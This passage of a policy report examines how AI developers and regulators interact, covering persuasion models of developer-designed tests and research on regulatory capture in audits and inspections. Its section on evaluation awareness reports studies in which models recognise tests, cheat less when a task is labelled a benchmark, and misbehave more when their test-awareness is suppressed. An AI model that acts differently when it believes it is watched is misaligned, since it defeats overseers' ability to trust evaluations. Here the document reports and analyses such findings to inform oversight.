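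A developer that expected the regulator's test could make its own test easier, so that 6/7 of unsafe models passed. Sixty unsafe models would then reach her test, 30 would pass it, and the unsafe share of her approvals would return to 50%. She would keep some of her test's benefit if the developer didn't know about it, or if she raised her standard. She would also keep some if her test caught more than 4/7 of unsafe models, because safe models would then outnumber unsafe ones among her approvals even if the developer's test passed every model.

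| Regulator's position | Unsafe models that pass the developer's test | Models approved | Unsafe share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief, 50% standard | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| Accurate belief, 90% standard | 5% | 33% | 10% |
| Believes 45% are safe, 50% standard | 82% | 87% | 66% |
| Believes 45% are safe, 90% standard | 9% | 36% | 17% |
| Accurate belief, 50% standard, own test, developer does not adjust | 43% | 45% | 33% |
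| Accurate belief, 50% standard, own test, developer adjusts | 86% | 60% | 50% |

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not predict how many dangerous models a real regulator would approve. Nobody knows what share of new models is safe, and safety is a matter of degree. A developer might also be unable to tune a test so precisely; *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a sender who doesn't know the true base rate. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would give the sender a larger gain, so 60% is the most a developer could achieve against a regulator with accurate beliefs and a 50% standard. They assume that the sender reports results honestly, whereas *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* lets the sender sometimes dictate the report. The example also gives the regulator the final decision, which AISI does not have.

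### When the developer decides how long to test

A developer that can choose when to stop testing may not need to design a clever test. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models approval as a process in which a firm pays for research a little at a time and everyone sees the results as they arrive. The paper compares three ways of dividing power between the firm and the regulator, based loosely on the history of American drug approval.

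In the early twentieth century, drug companies largely decided for themselves when to put a product on the market. Henry and Ottaviani model this as a firm that applies for approval once and a regulator that can only accept or refuse. The firm stops its research as soon as the evidence is just good enough for approval. If research is cheap and nobody minds waiting, the outcome approaches Kamenica and Gentzkow's, with the same excess of harmful approvals. An AI developer could therefore run a fair series of tests and still get the 60% approval rate by applying at the right moment.

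Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more power in 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people. The agency gradually gained the right to ask for more evidence. In Henry and Ottaviani's analysis, a regulator with this right demands more than the minimum before approving a product. But because the firm pays for the research, it gives up sooner when early results are poor, and abandons some products that would have turned out well.

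After 1962 the FDA could set its standard before research began. Henry and Ottaviani find that a regulator in this position should announce a somewhat lower standard than she would otherwise insist on, to encourage the firm to continue its research. Both sides gain from this arrangement, and it would eliminate mistakes altogether if research cost nothing and delay did no harm.

Research costs money, and delay can keep useful products from people who need them. Once Henry and Ottaviani account for both, leaving more control with the firm is often better for society. This is a serious argument against very demanding rules for AI testing, and it qualifies the earlier result that strictness has no downside. However, they count the firm's profit as part of the social benefit, and they assume the regulator's losses include all the harm from a bad product. The argument would be weaker for an AI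 model whose misuse could hurt people in countries the regulator does not represent.

Henry and Ottaviani add in a footnote that the outcome would be the same if the firm saw the results privately, as long as it could prove whatever it chose to disclose and the regulator could observe how long the research had lasted. If she cannot observe how long it lasted, she may be unable to tell a quick success from the best week of a long search.

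### Why AI demonstrations are weak evidence

An AI developer can influence a demonstration by choosing the prompts, the version of the model and which safeguards stay on. The safeguards alone can change the result completely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. If officials watched Fable refuse to help with a cyberattack, they would learn something about the risk from ordinary users, but very little about what someone with access to Mythos could do. A developer can also choose the more revealing version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous release reports risk tests on Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions.

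A further problem is that many models can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, frontier models did much better than chance at sorting transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include two AISI researchers, repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts. It measured how often a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family, and all three companies have released stronger models since.

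Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test, so their results show that models can recognise tests, but not how often they do so unprompted. Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found a behavioural gap above 1% in only five of 25 models, and a 2026 study in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers altered the model's internal workings to suppress its remarks about being tested, it became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

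The newest models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with a tempting shortcut, but in 7% after peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but an effect as large as Fable 5.2's would be enough to make a demonstration seriously misleading.

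In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a regulator cannot work out how far to discount a good result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a third-party evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

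Evaluation awareness can lead to bad approvals even if the developer is honest. In the release example, suppose the developer offers a test that exposes every unsafe model except the 3/7 that recognise it and behave well. The regulator would again approve 60% of models, and half of those would be unsafe. A second test of her own might not help. The earlier calculation assumed that it would catch half of the unsafe models that passed the developer's, but a model that recognised the first test may well recognise hers.

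## Experiments on favours, loyalty and who pays the auditor

Milgrom's buyer learns everything because she assumes the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people reason this way in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory game, one player saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player guessed the number and earned more for accuracy, while the first earned more when the guess was high. Players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones. Many of those who faced silence then guessed too high, as the silent players had expected. Repeated feedback made the guessers warier. A regulator seldom gets such feedback, because a developer that withholds a bad result has little reason to reveal it later.

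The guessers were too trusting even though they had no ties to the other player. Other researchers have added a tie, such as a small gift or membership of the same group, and measured how much it changes people's decisions.

### A small gift at someone else's expense

A favour might sway an official because she hopes for another one, as in Martimort's model, or because she feels she owes something in return. Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), in *You Owe Me*, designed an experiment that isolated the sense of obligation. They ran it with 356 students in Munich, and the version published in 2017 covered 740, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *You owe me* (2017). The figures below come from the 2012 version.

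One student played an expert who had to choose between two products for a client. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payoffs, so the expert could easily see which was worth more. She received a flat fee of 20 tokens for choosing in the client's interest. Before anyone knew what the products would be, one of the two producers could give her two tokens. The producer whose product she chose earned 16 tokens and the other earned nothing. Everyone was anonymous and changed partners each round, and the producers never learned which product she had picked. The gift therefore contained no information about quality and could not secure a favour in a later round.

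Experts chose a producer's product in 68% of rounds when he had given them a gift, twice the 34% when gifts were impossible.

| Value of the potential giver's product | No gifts possible | Gift given | Gift withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points above its rival | 92% | 93% | 56% |
| Equal to its rival | 42% | 85% | 26% |
| 2 points below | under 10% | 47% | almost never |
| 6 points below | under 10% | 49% | almost never |
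| All rounds | 34% | 68% | 21% |

When the gap was six points, the giver's product was clearly the worse choice, but experts still bought it for their clients about half the time. When buying for themselves, they chose it less than 5% of the time, even after a gift. Experts also punished producers who could have given a gift and didn't, often by rejecting the better product. If officials behave similarly, they could judge a developer that keeps a proper distance more harshly than one that is generous with its help.

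The experts estimated that 64% of their choices matched what the client would have wanted, and this estimate was almost exactly right. Nearly all of them also agreed that the producer had given the gift to influence them. The experiment is therefore a better model of knowing favouritism than of cultural capture.

Malmendier and Schmidt also tested some common remedies. Telling the client about the gift and the expert's choice barely helped. Experts still favoured the giver's product in 65% of rounds. In rounds where that product was six points worse, the share fell from 49% to 25% with disclosure, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tripling the gift made it less effective at swaying experts, perhaps because they had come to expect it or because it looked too much like a bribe. A limit on the size of gifts would therefore not have protected the clients.

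Paying experts a tenth of the client's profits worked better, and removed the effect of the gift when the giver's product was six points worse. But when a client could have shared profits and chose not to, experts bought the worse product 67% of the time. In their published article, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) likewise conclude that disclosure and limits on gift size may be ineffective.

Disclosure can even make matters worse. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) describes a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues, in which advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins and earned more if the guess was high. The advisers exaggerated, and the people they advised guessed much too high. Telling those people about the conflict of interest did not reduce the exaggeration.

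Applying these results to a government office requires caution. Judging by the number of rounds, only 24 students played the expert in the main version with gifts, and 12 in the version without, although the published sample was larger. Their clients couldn't complain or dismiss them, whereas a civil servant who made an obviously bad choice to benefit a company that had done her a favour would risk her career. On the other hand, she would know the people at the company, while the students were responding to an anonymous stranger.

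### Loyalty to a group

Favouritism can arise without gifts. Kwak's argument about shared identity drew on experiments with groups that meant almost nothing to their members. Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, measured how such groups affect people's generosity and willingness to punish. They sorted participants either by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, or by the colour of a slip drawn from an envelope. Participants then played simple games for money with members of their own group and the other group. In some versions, they first worked on a problem with their group by online chat.

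People who were ahead of their partner showed 47% more concern for a partner from their own group than for an outsider, and people who were behind showed 93% less envy towards a partner from their own group. They were also 19% more likely to reward a group member's good behaviour and 13% less likely to punish a group member's bad behaviour. The reduction in punishment is the most relevant result for regulators. It is fairly modest, but the groups had existed for less than a day.

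An experiment in Papua New Guinea, which Chen and Li review, put participants in a position closer to a regulator's. Helen Bernhard and colleagues let an observer punish someone who had shared money unfairly. Observers judged offenders from their own community more leniently. They also showed more concern for victims from their own community, which could make an inspector stricter if she identified with the public that a faulty product might harm.

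Group labels don't always have this much effect. Chen and Li cite work by Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman, who found that belonging to a team did not by itself overcome self-interest, but that solving problems together increased cooperation. Sharing a background with a developer's engineers might therefore affect an AI tester less than working with them for several weeks to find a model's faults.

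Sheryl Ball and Eckel reported in *The Economic Value of Status* (1998) that players received better offers when bargaining if the experimenters had marked them as high in status, even on trivial grounds. That supports Kwak's view that prestige can bring an industry favourable treatment even when it has no bearing on whether the industry is right.

### When the auditor believes the client

Accounting researchers have looked for these influences in professional judgement. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared participants' public statements with their private beliefs. Participants affiliated with an interested party shifted their judgements towards its interests, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their public and private judgements were consistent, so Moore and colleagues concluded that they believed their own biased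 assessments. If an official's trust in a developer works the same way, paying her to be accurate may not help, because she already believes her judgements are accurate.

Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, looked for a remedy that doesn't depend on money. Bauer gave auditors a case involving a client they had never dealt with. Those who identified more strongly with the client, because they shared its values, agreed more with its preferred accounting treatment. Reminding the auditors of their professional identity removed this difference and made them more skeptical.

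Bauer argues that auditors can come to identify with a client quickly, so replacing them every few years may not keep them independent. Reminding them of their profession would be cheaper, but it may not work. In Bauer's earlier thesis, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, auditors with a stronger professional identity did not agree less with the client, even after a reminder. A further experiment with a clear-cut accounting question was inconclusive, so loyalty may matter mainly when the right answer is uncertain, as it often is when someone has to decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. It is also unclear whether a reminder would still work on an official who had heard it every week for a year.

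Steven Salterio and a colleague, Koch, studied how highly experienced auditors respond to open pressure. According to the Smith School of Business' *Auditors Dilemma*, managers at a client asked the auditor to consider pending merger talks when deciding whether to correct the accounts. In one version, the managers only hinted at what they wanted. In another, they told the auditor to waive further corrections and said that keeping the client depended on the merger. Explicit pressure led to smaller corrections, and so did pressure from the auditor's own firm.

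Auditors who cared more about client relationships proposed smaller corrections, Newswise reports. But Salterio and Koch measured this attitude rather than assigning it, so some other difference between the auditors could explain the result. They also found that auditors who felt client pressure threatened their self-image as independent professionals proposed larger corrections. A developer that threatened to withdraw a model might therefore get a softer report from one tester and a harsher one from another.

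### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Gujarat, in western India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change how industrial plants got their pollution audits. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons of the year and sent the regulator a report. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

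The old system had some safeguards. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could take away its licence for false reporting. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

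The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues put 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, regardless of what the auditor reported. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within about two weeks.

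In the second year, the researchers also began paying auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This kept average pay at 45,000 rupees.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges repeated the auditors' measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of their readings in the narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

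The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings, but did not make the auditors completely honest. At plants under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm reported more violations at plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from the more honest firms choosing to join the experiment.

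About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the four economists' own research network, reports this as a 28% cut. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. A few very high readings at plants under the old rules also contributed to the difference, and limiting their influence reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

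The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because honest audits gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in under 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when they were more than ten times the limit. AISI cannot close or fine a company, so a more accurate AISI report might not change what a developer does.

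Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warned that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors. According to J-PAL, Gujarat nevertheless adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither the auditors nor the regulator any say in who audits a plant.

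### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The study had too few plants to test the changes separately, and some of the changes would probably have failed alone. Central payment would help little if plants could still look for a lenient auditor, and random assignment without repeat measurements would leave a plant free to bribe whichever auditor it was assigned.

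There is some evidence on the separate effect of paying auditors for accuracy, because the bonuses started a year later than the other new rules. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no such jump at the other plants. But the researchers did not choose at random which auditors got bonuses, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have contributed. The repeat measurements may also have had their own effect, since audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if one of their clients had recently received a surprise visit.

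The experiment shows that the old arrangement corrupted reports, but not whether personal ties between plants and auditors made the corruption worse. Random assignment took away the plant's power to dismiss its auditor and also broke up any working relationship they had. No group of plants chose and paid auditors they didn't know, or kept familiar auditors who received a fixed fee from the state.

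The auditors' readings also involved less judgement than many decisions about AI. A laboratory can measure the particulates coming out of a chimney, and many of the false reports seem to have been invented numbers rather than sincere mistakes. This may explain why rewards appeared to improve accuracy in Gujarat but incentives did not remove the bias that Moore and colleagues found. An auditor who knows a figure is false can correct it once accuracy is rewarded, but one who has come to believe the client's version must first realise that it is wrong.

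The Gujarat experiment is therefore most relevant to third-party evaluators that developers hire and can choose not to rehire. It is less informative about a salaried AISI tester whose income doesn't depend on the developer but who has worked with its staff for three years and usually believes them.

### Where inspectors' judgement helps

Random assignment worked well in Gujarat, but the same four economists found a reason to leave officials some discretion in a separate experiment on the state's own inspections. The experiment covered 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL, and randomly gave some of them extra inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) used the results to estimate what would happen if the regulator chose all its visits by lottery.

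When officials could choose which plants to inspect, they concentrated heavily on those they expected to be the dirtiest. These might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though officials had poor information about how much each plant polluted. Better measurements would have made their choices more effective still.

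The two Gujarat studies are compatible because they concern different decisions. The audit experiment assigned auditors to plants at random, while in the inspection study officials' judgement helped decide which plants to examine. An agency could assign its testers at random and still let them follow up a suspicion about a particular AI model. But the threefold advantage of discretion comes from a simulation based on one state's factories, and it would shrink, or even reverse, if officials used their discretion to avoid companies they liked.

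The researchers decided when gifts were possible and which plants came under the new audit rules, and in some sessions they put people into groups at random, so they can say with some confidence that these conditions changed people's behaviour. The experiments don't show how much a career regulator changes over five or ten years of dealing with the same firm, because the Munich sessions lasted about an hour and the Gujarat auditors were private contractors whose pay changed along with their clients. To measure the effect of familiarity on regulators, someone would have to randomly assign inspectors to firms they knew and firms they didn't, for years, and then establish independently which faults the inspectors had missed. None of these researchers did that, so estimates of the effect's size have to come from the records of inspectors who returned to the same firms in the ordinary course of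 their work.

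## Inspection records and surveys of supervisors

A familiarity effect is a change in what an inspector reports caused by having dealt with the same firm before. Simply comparing familiar inspectors with those new to a firm in official records can be misleading. A troubled factory tends to get more visits, and therefore more repeat visits, than a well-run one, so its regular inspector may look strict only because there is more to find. The better studies compare the same firm under different inspectors, or use chance events that changed which inspectors visited which firms.

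### Restaurants and factories

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) compares the violations that restaurant hygiene inspectors in Florida reported on a second visit with those that new inspectors reported after taking over. New inspectors reported 13–18% more violations than returning ones, even after Jin and Lee accounted for differences in how strict inspectors are and which faults they care about.

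Improvements in the restaurants can't easily explain this. The new inspector came later, when the owner had had more time to fix problems, so improvement would have left less to report. Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. An inspector who knows a kitchen, even one who dislikes its owner, may go straight to the fridge that was too warm last time and miss a new problem by the sink.

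Another study by Jin and Lee, *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (2013), makes inattention more plausible. Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 violations they might check for. Using records from July 2003 to June 2009, Jin and Lee found that the device led inspectors to detect 11% more violations. Inspectors had presumably been overlooking violations before they had it. Inattention could therefore account for much of the familiarity effect, although the two figures come from different comparisons.

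The effect was smaller in factory audits. Many brands hire private firms, known as social auditors, to check whether suppliers follow rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed one of the largest firms' records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared each factory with itself at other times, allowing for the year, the size of the audit team and the number of earlier audits. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 compared with an average of 6.5.

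The firm told the researchers that it chose auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader. That makes it less likely that returning auditors were sent to better factories. Short and colleagues also estimated how other features of an audit changed the count, so the effect of familiarity can be compared with theirs.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
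|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, rather than the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| All-female team rather than all-male | 0.35 more |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member | 0.14 more |
| Factory's second audit rather than its first | 0.9 fewer |
| Factory's third audit rather than its first | 2.2 fewer |
| Factory's fourth audit rather than its first | 2.8 fewer |

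The last three rows bear on whether fewer reported violations mean leniency or real improvement. At a factory's fourth audit, auditors reported nearly three fewer violations than at its first, even after the analysis controlled for whether any of the auditors had inspected that factory before. Factories may have fixed what earlier audits exposed, or their managers may have learned what to hide. Auditors can only return to factories that have already been audited, so a researcher who ignored this trend would have attributed much of the fall to familiarity.

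Teams with longer-serving auditors reported more violations, although each extra year of experience added less. Auditors therefore seem to get better at finding faults as they learn the job, yet report fewer at a factory they already know. These auditors recorded a simple yes or no on items such as locked exits and missing first-aid supplies. That leaves little room for false alarms, so the lower counts at familiar factories probably don't come from auditors learning to recognise them.

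Short and colleagues could not establish why returning auditors reported less. They suggest that auditors may look mainly for the problems they found last time, or may come to share the managers' point of view. Unlike in Gujarat, nobody repeated the auditors' checks, so the unreported violations may also have been trivial. Short and colleagues cite research on government inspectors which found that new recruits tended to write up everything, while veterans left out violations they judged harmless. Johnson, Almanza and Nelson (2014), in *Factors That Influence Whether Health Inspectors Write Down Violations on Inspection Reports*, mention a similar difference in how much risk experienced and inexperienced inspectors associated with words such as "soiled" and "filthy". A shorter list of violations may therefore reflect good judgement, but researchers need to know what happened after the inspection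 to tell whether it does.

### Recalls, sanctions and accidents

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) studied factories supplying medical devices to the American market. It covered 4,767 FDA inspections and 2,863 later recalls, according to a summary by the operations research association INFORMS, *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). Inspection results predicted a plant's future recalls well only if the investigator had never inspected that plant before. The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit and 57% higher after the third. Siemsen suggested that plants might relax their standards once their managers knew the investigator.

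The figure for third visits is based on fairly few cases. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits. In 1,147 of the 1,570 repeat visits, the same investigator had carried out the plant's previous inspection. In the other 423, someone else had inspected the plant since that investigator's last visit.

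The appendix's coefficients imply that each extra consecutive visit by the same investigator went with a recall risk about 22% higher, while each extra visit after a break went with a risk about 40% lower. Knowing a plant may therefore help an investigator as long as a colleague sometimes takes a turn. The colleague might catch what the regular investigator had stopped noticing, or managers might take more care if they can't predict who will come. The size of the benefit is uncertain because few visits followed a break.

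Another result in the appendix suggests that counting penalties could fail to detect capture. Investigators who had visited a plant more often were no less likely to conclude that it needed official action, the most serious of three possible outcomes, even though recall risk rose. An AI institute that tracked only how often its testers gave a developer a bad report might likewise see a steady rate while the reports became less informative.

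Differences between plants could still explain some of the pattern. Plants making devices that needed the FDA's most demanding form of approval tended to have more familiar investigators, and may have more recalls regardless of who inspects them. Ball and colleagues allowed for this, and also found that a plant's recent recalls did not predict how familiar its investigator would be. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

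On 1 October 2003, the American offshore regulator closed its inspection office in Corpus Christi, Texas, and began running the district's inspections of oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico from Lake Jackson. Inspectors who knew the platforms less well began to visit them. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013), in *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence*, compared the change there with changes in districts that the closure did not affect. They found that less familiar inspectors imposed more severe sanctions.

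An inspector can issue a warning, order the company to stop using one piece of equipment, or halt all production. Halting production costs a large platform more than $900,000 a day, by one official estimate. Platform staff have reportedly tried to dissuade inspectors from imposing sanctions with remarks such as "there goes my bonus", or by mentioning a sick wife and the risk of losing their job. An inspector would probably find such appeals harder to refuse from someone they had known for years.

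Muehlenbachs and colleagues found no significant effect of familiarity on oil spills, blowouts, injuries or deaths in the six or 12 months after an inspection. They suggest that even the heavier sanctions may have been too weak to make companies invest in safety. Serious accidents are also rare, so any improvement would be hard to detect. Medical device plants showed almost the reverse pattern, with official verdicts staying about as severe but recalls becoming more likely.

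The closure may have changed more than familiarity, because inspectors now covered a wider area from one airport and bad weather was more likely to disrupt their plans and alter the size of their teams. *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2016), by the same researchers, uses this disruption. When weather cut off part of the area, the office sent the inspectors assigned there to join colleagues on other platforms. A platform could therefore get an extra inspector for reasons unrelated to its safety record.

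Adding an inspector increased both the number and the severity of sanctions. Some of this could be because larger teams notice more violations, but the 2013 paper reports that they were also more severe about the violations they detected. In a 2015 version of the research, Muehlenbachs and colleagues suggest that companies may find several inspectors harder to influence than one, and that inspectors may resist pressure better when a colleague is present. They calculate that one more inspector added more severity than a typical inspection produced in total. A regulator could therefore get tougher enforcement by sending larger teams on fewer trips, although the fall in accidents after visits by larger teams was not statistically significant.

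AISI could not yet repeat most of these comparisons on its own work. Short and colleagues needed nearly 17,000 audits to detect a difference of 4%, whereas AISI has tested a few dozen models. With so few tests, AISI could easily miss even an effect as large as the one in Florida's restaurants, especially as each new model differs from the last. If it found no evidence of a familiarity effect among its testers, that would be only weak evidence that there was none.

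### Banks with two supervisors, and banks with a distant one

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) compared state and federal agencies that took turns examining the same American banks. The timetable was fixed, so neither agency could choose to examine a bank only when it was doing well. Federal supervisors lowered banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks were also more likely to fail where state supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts.

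Agarwal and colleagues linked state supervisors' greater leniency mainly to how much weight each agency gave to the local economy, and partly to the agencies' resources. Capture is a natural explanation because state supervisors work closer to local banks, but the study found no support for the idea that they were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at banks. A supervisor who avoids a downgrade because it might reduce lending in a struggling town may sincerely be trying to serve the public, even if the bank later fails at greater cost. The study compares agencies rather than individuals, so it doesn't show that examiners became more lenient the longer they knew a bank.

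In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that distance can also do harm. After an American bank regulator closed some of its local offices, the banks those offices had supervised took on more debt and became more likely to fail than similar banks elsewhere. This suggests that closeness does more than make supervisors lenient, since otherwise the banks should have become safer once their supervisors were further away.

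In the Gulf, by contrast, an office closure led to stricter enforcement and no detectable change in safety. One reason for the difference may be the kind of evidence inspectors need. Someone still visited each platform at least once a year with a list of possible violations, and an inspector who doesn't know the operator can still test whether a safety valve works. It is harder for a stranger to judge whether a bank's main borrowers are in trouble or whether its managers are being frank. Distance is therefore likely to do more harm when officials depend on context and informal information.

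Closeness can make an official both better informed and more lenient. A bank manager might tell a local supervisor that several loans are late because of a delayed harvest. The supervisor knows the farms and can check the story, which an official 300 miles away might have to judge on paper. But she also knows the manager and the farmers, so she may give them another three months when the figures justify only one. A researcher would find that closeness made her better or worse at her job depending on whether the researcher measured her knowledge or her strictness.

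Familiarity with a developer matters more for some parts of AI testing than for others. A newcomer could run a standard set of dangerous requests on a model and count the refusals. A tester who has worked with the developer before is more likely to notice that a familiar test is missing from the developer's report, or that a result looks odd given how the company trains its models. An institute that kept its testers at a distance from developers would protect routine tests from capture with little loss of quality, but its testers could become worse at noticing such problems.

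### Asking supervisors about themselves

Records of what officials did don't show how they felt about the firms they dealt with. For *Corrupt or Collaborative?* (2016), the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, had consultants interview 73 people in finance and its regulation during 2015. Most did not regard capture as a persistent or harmful problem. Most acknowledged that personal relationships between regulators and firms mattered, and interviewees generally agreed that more contact led to better regulation.

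The Institute's interviews are weak evidence that capture is rare. Only 22 of the 73 interviewees were regulators, and most of the others worked for the kind of firm that would benefit from capture. The Institute also defined capture as "the corruption of the regulatory process", so someone who had sincerely come to share the industry's views would have no corruption to report. The interviews are better evidence that people on both sides value close contact and would probably resist losing it.

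Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, measured officials' attitudes more systematically. Both researchers worked at the Dutch central bank, which supervises the health of financial institutions. They sent an anonymous survey to all supervisors at the bank and at the Netherlands' other financial supervisor, which oversees the conduct of firms and markets, and analysed 254 responses. On average, these respondents had spent 4.9 years in the financial industry before joining and about six years as supervisors.

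The survey measured how far supervisors identified with the industry by asking, for example, whether they took criticism of it as "a personal insult" or called its members "we" rather than "they". The average score was 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, so most did not feel strongly attached to the industry. They identified more with their own profession as supervisors, with an average of 4.5.

Supervisors who had spent longer in the industry identified with it more. The standardised coefficient was 0.18, so an extra 6.4 years in the industry (one standard deviation) went with an identification score 0.18 standard deviations higher. Supervisors who identified more with the industry tended to perform worse at work, with a coefficient of −0.17. Performance scores varied little, so this amounts to a difference of only about 0.12 points on a seven-point scale.

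The simple correlation between identifying with the industry and performance was −0.05, too weak to distinguish from chance. Veltrop and de Haan found a negative link only when they compared supervisors who identified to a similar degree with their own profession. Supervisors who identified with the industry also tended to identify with their profession, which was associated with better self-reported performance and partly offset the negative link. The adjustment is legitimate, but it makes the result depend on having measured both attitudes well.

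A strong professional identity also appeared to protect supervisors' performance from the effect of identifying with the industry. The interaction between the two identities had a coefficient of 0.17. The estimates imply that the coefficient between identifying with the industry and performance was about −0.37 for supervisors whose professional identification was one standard deviation below average, and about −0.03, close to zero, for those one standard deviation above. This agrees with Bauer's experiment, in which reminding auditors of their profession removed the effect of identifying with a client. It also fits the finding that better-trained factory auditors reported more violations, if training strengthens people's sense of professional duty as well as their skills.

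However, supervisors supplied the performance scores themselves, by estimating how their boss would rate them on statements such as whether they adequately completed their assigned duties. The average answer was 6.1 out of 7, and the scores correlated at only 0.17 with the formal yearly evaluations that respondents reported. Veltrop and de Haan write that former industry staff are more lenient, but they did not measure leniency, and a supervisor could complete every assigned duty on time and still believe whatever a bank told him.

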